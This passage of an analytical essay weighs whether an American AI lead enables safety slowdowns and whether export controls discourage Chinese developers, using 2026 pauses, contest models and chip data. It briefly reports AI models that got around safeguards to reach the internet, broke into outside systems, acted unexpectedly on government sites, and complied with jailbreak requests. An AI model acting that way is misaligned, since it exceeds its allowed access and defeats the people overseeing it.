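Parrack's calculation has the same limit. Suppose an American laboratory is three months ahead of an American rival with equal compute. If the leader slows its research to China's speed and the rival doesn't, the rival catches up in about six and a half months.

A national lead can therefore improve safety only if a common rule binds all the American companies, which is why Amodei's plan includes coordination among them. He notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Anthropic's point about hesitant governments is relevant because a government that feels safely ahead can more easily accept such a rule.

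The United States may not want a slowdown. In September President Trump said that the country was "leading China by a lot", would keep it that way and would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The White House did support embedded outside evaluators in a voluntary accord (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), but evaluators alone don't limit the speed of development.

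### Measuring a lead and keeping it

Companies have only recently begun to publish figures that would show who is ahead. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and the loss measures how well the model has learned to compress text. Pachocki proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and that each promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

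The loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss can therefore have very different abilities, and a company could stay within a limit on loss while improving its models in the second stage.

Better measurement can also do harm if it shows rivals that they are close, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

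Parrack calls a lead that others can steal "functionally illusory". China could distil American models, copy research secrets or steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and that they get round export controls with smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

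Theft does more damage to a leader that has paused development, because a leader still developing would soon have a better model than the stolen one. If a rival has a 3% chance each month of stealing the leader's best model, the chance over a year-long pause is 31%. Parrack uses the risk of theft to argue for pacing, because laboratories need time to secure themselves against spies. The argument works only if they use the first part of a slowdown for security.

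### What made companies slow down in 2026

In the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. According to the think tank IFP, they said that companies were close to fully automating this research and that doing so would bring serious risks. The letter isn't an example of a leader easing off, because its signatories worked for competing companies and asked for something that would apply to all of them.

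OpenAI announced a pause in August. According to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to deploy, and its largest run was still on hold. OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Staff departures may also have played a part. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that several senior safety staff had left, and that Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought more researchers would have gone without a pause.

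OpenAI was one of the two front-runners, but not clearly ahead. A month later, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, after someone gave them internet access by mistake. Anthropic, arguably the leader, carried on, while OpenAI slowed down after a more serious accident.

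In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) gives another cause, an internal model that got around its safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, according to the newsletter Moveable Feed (*The AI Pause That Should Change the Question*, 2026), OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model because its researchers had found serious risks in testing. OpenAI had no comfortable lead at the time, and the behaviour of its models seems to have driven both decisions.

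Anthropic's decision in November fits the argument for a large lead better, because no accident prompted it. The company's statement, in Amodei's second essay, describes a delay to one stage of work, though some headlines called it a pause. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

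Anthropic was at the front of the field by then, but Amodei did not say that a lead had made the delay possible. The essay calls six weeks "very substantial" because leads in this race are so short, which makes the delay a sacrifice rather than a use of spare time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the delay had become easier because OpenAI had lost about as much time and Chinese companies were falling behind. If that guess is right, Anthropic slowed down when its rivals did.

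Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that staff would probably expose such a trick. Pretraining loss couldn't show whether this was happening, since it doesn't measure progress in those later stages.

### What else a lead is good for

A leader may have better uses for its lead than safety. In the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the American lead is still growing in 2028, the world economy runs on American AI, and new allies strengthen the lead. The lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, but American laboratories do not slow down in this scenario or in the one Anthropic warns against.

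The paper offers evidence that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A US government centre found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This suggests that whoever is behind is less careful, as several theoretical models predict. But the evidence does not show that a longer lead would make American laboratories more careful, because the two groups also differ in their laws, customers and resources. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

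Anthropic also expects China to be more willing to discuss safety when the American lead is large. But in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader shares knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint, a leader that is too far ahead may no longer want a deal.

Even a company that cares mainly about safety has a reason to keep its lead. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's good practices because job candidates and customers reward them. Amodei writes that this works better if the company is in front, though being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate", so reaching it isn't worth speeding up the race. Mowshowitz also argues that a company doesn't need the lead for this, since it can set an example from second place.

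Slowing down can also be good business. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that calls for pacing may be sincere, but notes that leading laboratories would benefit from time to clear the backlogs that rapid advances create. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that while OpenAI was weighing a slowdown in September, it was so short of chips that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A slowdown costs less when customers are waiting for the chips it frees. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors do not seem to have punished the company.

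### How much safety extra time buys

Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models show plenty of it, so researchers would have something to study during a pause.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. If so, Greenblatt's Plans B and C can reduce the risk but not by enough, whoever is ahead.

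Lifland also estimates how much each measure would delay dangerous AI. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
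| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If so, Anthropic's delay also shortened its lead by far less than six weeks. The delay may still be worthwhile if it means better security is in place before there is a more powerful model to steal.

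Safety also takes compute. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors, 财联社 reported. In this case safety work and racing compete for the same chips, as the argument for a large lead requires. A company with plenty of compute can bear the cost more easily than one that is short of it, even if their models are equally good.

Careful development may not be slower overall. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, which a steadier pace might have avoided. A developer that accepted this would take more care whether or not it had a lead.

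### Objections to slowing down and to racing

Some critics think that any slowdown helps China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump in treating AI as a contest to win. A shared limit on American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and the lead is short. If American laboratories worked at half of China's speed for a year, they would lose six months, which may be all the lead they have. Parrack answers that American laboratories could cut their research substantially and still match China. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Both answers assume that the compute advantage lasts, so Amodei wants to keep export controls while slowing down.

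Other critics reject the idea of a race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. Factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too, so a slightly better model may not bring military dominance. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. An overwhelming American lead might also provoke China, which is the danger behind the threats of sabotage described earlier.

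Anthropic concedes in its paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finishing line, and it describes a continuing contest for advantage instead. Without a finishing line, a leader that uses six months of its lead on safety must either regain those months or face the next, more capable generation of models with a smaller lead.

Karpf objects to letting companies set the pace, especially the one that is winning. A limit that holds every company to the same speed also protects the leader. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Under this plan, the United States would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

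## Chinese AI under a compute gap as a test of discouragement

American export controls have made advanced chips scarce and expensive for Chinese AI developers. In theory, higher costs should discourage a competitor that is already behind, so China is a real-world test of the discouragement effect. It is only a rough test, because developers who can't buy chips may behave much like developers who are discouraged.

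### What each theory predicts

Suppose two developers in a lottery contest each value winning at 100 and pay 1 for each unit of progress, so each spends 25. If controls then triple the cost of progress for one of them, its chance of winning falls to 25%. It cuts its spending to 18.75, which buys only 6.25 units of progress, and the leader also cuts back to 18.75. The laggard's progress has fallen by 75% but its spending by only 25%, so a discouraged developer could still be spending heavily.

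Fear of losing can offset the cut by raising the laggard's stake. If the stake triples along with the laggard's cost per unit of progress, it still makes 25 units of progress but spends 75 on them. Raising the stake by about 22% is enough to keep its spending at 25, so steady spending is weak evidence of great fear.

Suppose instead that the laggard's costs have not changed, but it can get only enough chips for 6.25 units of progress. The leader's best reply is again 18.75, so each side makes as much progress as it did when the laggard's costs tripled. But the discouraged laggard wants no more chips at the price it faces, while the constrained one would pay up to 3 for another unit of progress that costs 1 at official prices, so it has a reason to queue, pay smugglers or rent chips abroad.

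| Situation of the laggard | Its progress | Its spending | Does it want more chips at the going price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 25 | 25 | No |
| Costs triple | 6.25 | 18.75 | No |
| Costs and stake both triple | 25 | 75 | No |
| Chip supply capped | 6.25 | 6.25 | Yes, and it would pay up to three times as much |

A laggard can also move its effort to another contest. Suppose it has 12 units of compute to divide between the frontier race, where the prize is 100, and a market for cheap models, where the prize is 50 and rivals use 12 units. Both are lottery contests. If the leader uses 12 units in the frontier race, the laggard does best to put about 9 there. If the leader uses 48, the laggard does best to put in only about 5 and use the rest on cheap models. Its total effort is the same, but it puts much less into the race that worries people most.

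The useful data are whether chips go unsold in China, how much extra buyers pay for them, whether developers turn to a new source when an old one closes, and how they divide their compute between frontier training and other work. To measure a particular rule's effect, one would compare companies that relied on the banned chips with similar companies that did not, before and after the rule.

### The gap in chips

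Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and uses Huawei's chip sales to identify the chips probably inside. It puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a common unit, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

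A country can spread its chips over many sites, so total production matters more. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The article summarises a longer report by the research group Epoch AI, which gives the underlying estimates.

| Measure | China | United States | Chinese figure as a share of the American |
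|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of Horinger and Colossus 2, in H100 equivalents | 81,000 | About 1.1 million | 7% |
| AI chips produced in 2026 by Huawei and Nvidia | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Compute in those chips, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 4% |
| Peak calculating speed per dollar, Ascend 950DT and Nvidia B300 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 30% |

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia overstates the gap in computing power available to Chinese and American developers, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese developers have also used chips from Nvidia and other Chinese companies. As described earlier, Parrack estimated the gap at about 9 to 1 between the two countries and 3.5 to 1 between a leading laboratory in each.

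The last row of the table comes closest to showing a cost disadvantage, but the disadvantage depends on the task. Epoch AI finds that the two chips may offer the same value for money on tasks limited by how fast a chip can read its memory.

Supply is the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and only 240,000 on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The other 750,000 use slower memory and suit one stage of running a finished model, when it processes the user's prompt. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made for it in 2028, its output would reach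 only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### The gap in models

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than these ratios suggest. In October, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated in internal discussions that the best American models were about three to six months ahead, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, as summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. Brookings, a research institute, puts the gap at "several months or more".

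The gap is wider for some abilities. In July, British and American government institutes published a test of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

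By Parrack's figures, a leading American laboratory that used all its compute for research would extend its lead over its Chinese rival by about ten months of Chinese progress every year. But Chinese developers have stayed close behind for about two years, so something else must have been helping them.

A single training run takes only part of a laboratory's compute, so a laboratory with much less compute than the leader may still be able to train a competitive model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any one run. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute, the laggard has 20, and a competitive model takes 10 to train. Both can train one, but the leader then has 90 units left for experiments and customers, while the laggard has 10.

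The other reason is access to American technology through smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. According to Parekh, Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through foreign data centres, which were vital for training Kimi K3. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, in a joint report that recommends penalties for illicit copying.

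By November 2026 all three routes were closing. The United States had cracked down on smuggling about a year earlier, and renting abroad then became more popular. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively. Chinese researchers told The Information that the companies' newest models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Since 19 November, data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil have needed an American licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users, although existing sites have 90 days to get one. Nvidia also announced a halt to all sales to China, and Beijing had already been blocking imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

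The DeepSeek researchers thought the gap could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. By their estimate, distillation accounts for three to six months of Chinese progress. Developers' move from smuggled chips to rented ones also fits a constrained laggard better than a discouraged one, which would have had less reason to look for another source.

### How hard Chinese companies are trying

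The investment bank Jefferies compared capital spending by Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent with that of the three largest American cloud businesses. The table uses Jefferies' figures, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力* (2026).

| Capital spending | Chinese companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the second quarter of 2026, from a year earlier | 105% | 88% |
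| Growth over the past four quarters | 30% | 76% |
| As a share of total sales, second quarter | 25% | 33% |
| As a share of cloud revenue, second quarter | 176% | 130% |
| As a share of cloud revenue, past four quarters | 111% | 119% |

Over a full year, Chinese spending grew much more slowly than American spending, as theory would predict for either a discouraged or a constrained laggard. But Chinese spending grew faster in the latest quarter in the table. Chinese companies also spend about as much relative to their cloud revenue as American companies do.

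The three Chinese companies spend much less in absolute terms. They spent 126 billion yuan, or about $19 billion, in the second quarter. Brookings puts the planned spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for the year, an average of more than $160 billion a quarter.

The increase continued in the third quarter, when Alibaba and Tencent alone spent 131.9 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan of that, up 60% from a year earlier. At that pace it would spend about $30 billion a year, compared with the roughly $18 billion a year implied by its plan to invest at least $53 billion in AI over three years.

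This has cost Alibaba a good deal. TechNode reported in *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) that the company's capital spending rose 75% in the June quarter while its profit fell 76%. In the September quarter, its cash outflow exceeded its inflow by 34.5 billion yuan, up from 21.8 billion a year earlier, a change Alibaba attributed mainly to cloud infrastructure.

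More spending does not necessarily mean more compute. Alibaba's explanation for the 60% rise includes higher chip and component prices and the timing of its purchases, as well as faster expansion, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

State money also makes this test harder to interpret. The House committee describes China's free release of its models as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. A subsidy that offsets part of the cost of the controls would keep companies investing even if their own stake had not changed.

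### Signs that chips are the limit

Several companies have blamed a shortage of chips, rather than a lack of interest, for holding them back. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the latest American restrictions "unfortunate" and said that training the company's next model would take longer. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud services grew 53% in the September quarter, but its chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that growth might slow to between 30% and 45% until the company's own chips arrived. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) adds that Alibaba's plan for 20 gigawatts of data centres might shrink for the same reason.

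Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei shelved the global launch of its AI chips in September because demand within China exceeded supply. If Chinese developers were mainly discouraged, Huawei would more likely have chips to spare.

Developers are replacing American chips with Chinese ones where they can. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed itself, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Wu told investors that Chinese computing power was developing "faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware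 Claims* examines. Wu and Meituan both have reasons to sound optimistic, but a company that had given up on the frontier would be unlikely to move its training to unfamiliar hardware.

Horinger shows both the effort to expand China's AI computing capacity and the limits on it. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the site's capacity rose from 19,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026 and should reach 104,000 by the end of the year. But only one more building was under construction in August, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028.

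At least four companies besides DeepSeek are also still competing. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in the summer, Baidu released a preview of Ernie 5.5 Flash on 12 November, and Alibaba and Tencent both have models in training. However, releases don't show how much compute went into each model.

### A move towards cheap and open models

Global Times reports that Chinese developers now compete less on model size and more on cost, the later stages of training and how well their models run on Chinese chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* cites both limited resources and the government's priorities as the reasons for the shift to other kinds of progress.

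Much of the competition is over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The House committee found that Chinese ones are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best models. Parekh notes that Chinese models led worldwide use this year on OpenRouter, a service that sells programmers access to many companies' models.

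Giving a model away suits a developer that is short of chips, because the people who use it supply the computing power. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American data centres therefore help Chinese models spread. A developer that could not get enough Nvidia chips to serve foreign customers can still reach them.

This fits the prediction that laggards move to another contest, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers lost hope of reaching the frontier. A laggard that divides scarce compute sensibly would do the same, as in the example with 12 units. Releasing open models could even help them stay in the frontier race, if wide use brings in customers, engineers or money for the next training run.

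### What Chinese laboratory heads expect

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers a summit that Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, was asked how likely a Chinese company was to overtake the American leaders within three to five years. He answered "Below 20 percent" and added that even 20% was "very optimistic" (Liu, *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*).

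In a lottery contest, a contestant with a 20% chance of winning spends 36% less than one with the same stake and an even chance. A 56% larger stake would make up the difference. This calculation is only a guide, because Lin gave the odds for all Chinese companies together, and each also competes for prizes that don't require overtaking anyone. Still, Alibaba sharply raised its capital spending over the following months. Either it had reasons to invest besides overtaking OpenAI, or it had come to see the stakes as higher.

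Lin also said that OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to research on the next generation of models, while at Alibaba "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources" (quoted by the website 3DTested). This is the best available evidence on how a Chinese laboratory divides its chips, and it points to a shortage. A shortage can have the same effect as discouragement, because the laboratory serves its customers first and uses only the remaining chips for frontier research.

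Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned at the same summit that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Executives there named limited compute and export controls as major obstacles, with American infrastructure 10 to 100 times larger.

The clearest sign of discouragement came after the new rules in November, when a researcher at a leading Chinese technology company told The Information that he and many of his colleagues were thinking of leaving AI training altogether. This is one anonymous account from a bad month, but people who train models are scarce, and losing them would hurt even a well-funded company.

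### When a lead feeds itself

Chinese companies may keep trying and still fall further behind. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models when an early lead in artificial general intelligence becomes permanent. It tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions, their capital.

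Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use teaches developers how to improve the technology. The profits pay for more hardware, which allows still wider use. But ideas spread to the follower, and the leader can't expand its stock of capital instantly, which both weaken this feedback. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found that either the lead fades or the feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

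Suppose feedback adds 30% to the gap between leader and follower each year and copying removes 40%, so the gap shrinks by 10% a year. If tighter controls cut the effect of copying to 20%, the gap grows by 10% a year and doubles in a little over seven years. When feedback and copying nearly balance, a small change in how easily the follower learns from the leader can decide whether the gap grows or shrinks.

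A leader can pass the threshold with AI that speeds up its own development, but Sytsma finds that wide use and reinvested profits can be enough on their own. When the lead comes from use and profits alone, the follower can delay or avoid being left behind, and it does best to act while the gap is small. Once the leader has pulled away through self-improving AI, the follower can do little.

The American campaign against distillation and rented chips weakens one of the forces that close the gap, while China's push for wide adoption strengthens its own feedback. If Chinese leaders believe a lead will soon become permanent, they have more to lose by waiting and so have a reason to spend heavily now.

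But Sytsma's model can't show whether a laggard gets discouraged, because it fixes in advance the share of income each economy saves. It also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, with no accidents or loss of control.

### Which prediction fits

There is fairly strong evidence against the simplest prediction, that a laggard facing a large compute gap chooses to stop trying. Chinese companies have kept training models, raised their spending even though this hurt them somewhat, bought all the chips Huawei can make, and looked for new sources of chips as old ones closed.

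The reason for the spending is harder to establish. Fear of losing would explain it, but so would AI's growing commercial value, which has also led American companies to spend much more. Revenue from Alibaba's AI products has more than doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, so the company could have ordinary business reasons to invest.

The evidence best fits a chip shortage combined with a partial move towards cheap, open models. Discouragement may play a part in that move, since a company that thinks its odds of winning are below 20% has less reason to save its scarce chips for frontier research. Published figures can't settle this, because companies don't report how they divide their compute.

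Nearly all of the spending figures also predate the November rules. Those rules should allow a better test, because they affect some companies much more than others. Moonshot relied on foreign data centres and has already scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, while Alibaba has chips of its own. If Moonshot pays more for Chinese chips and keeps training large models, the shortage was probably holding it back. If it turns to applications even when it could get the chips, that would be better evidence of discouragement than any so far.
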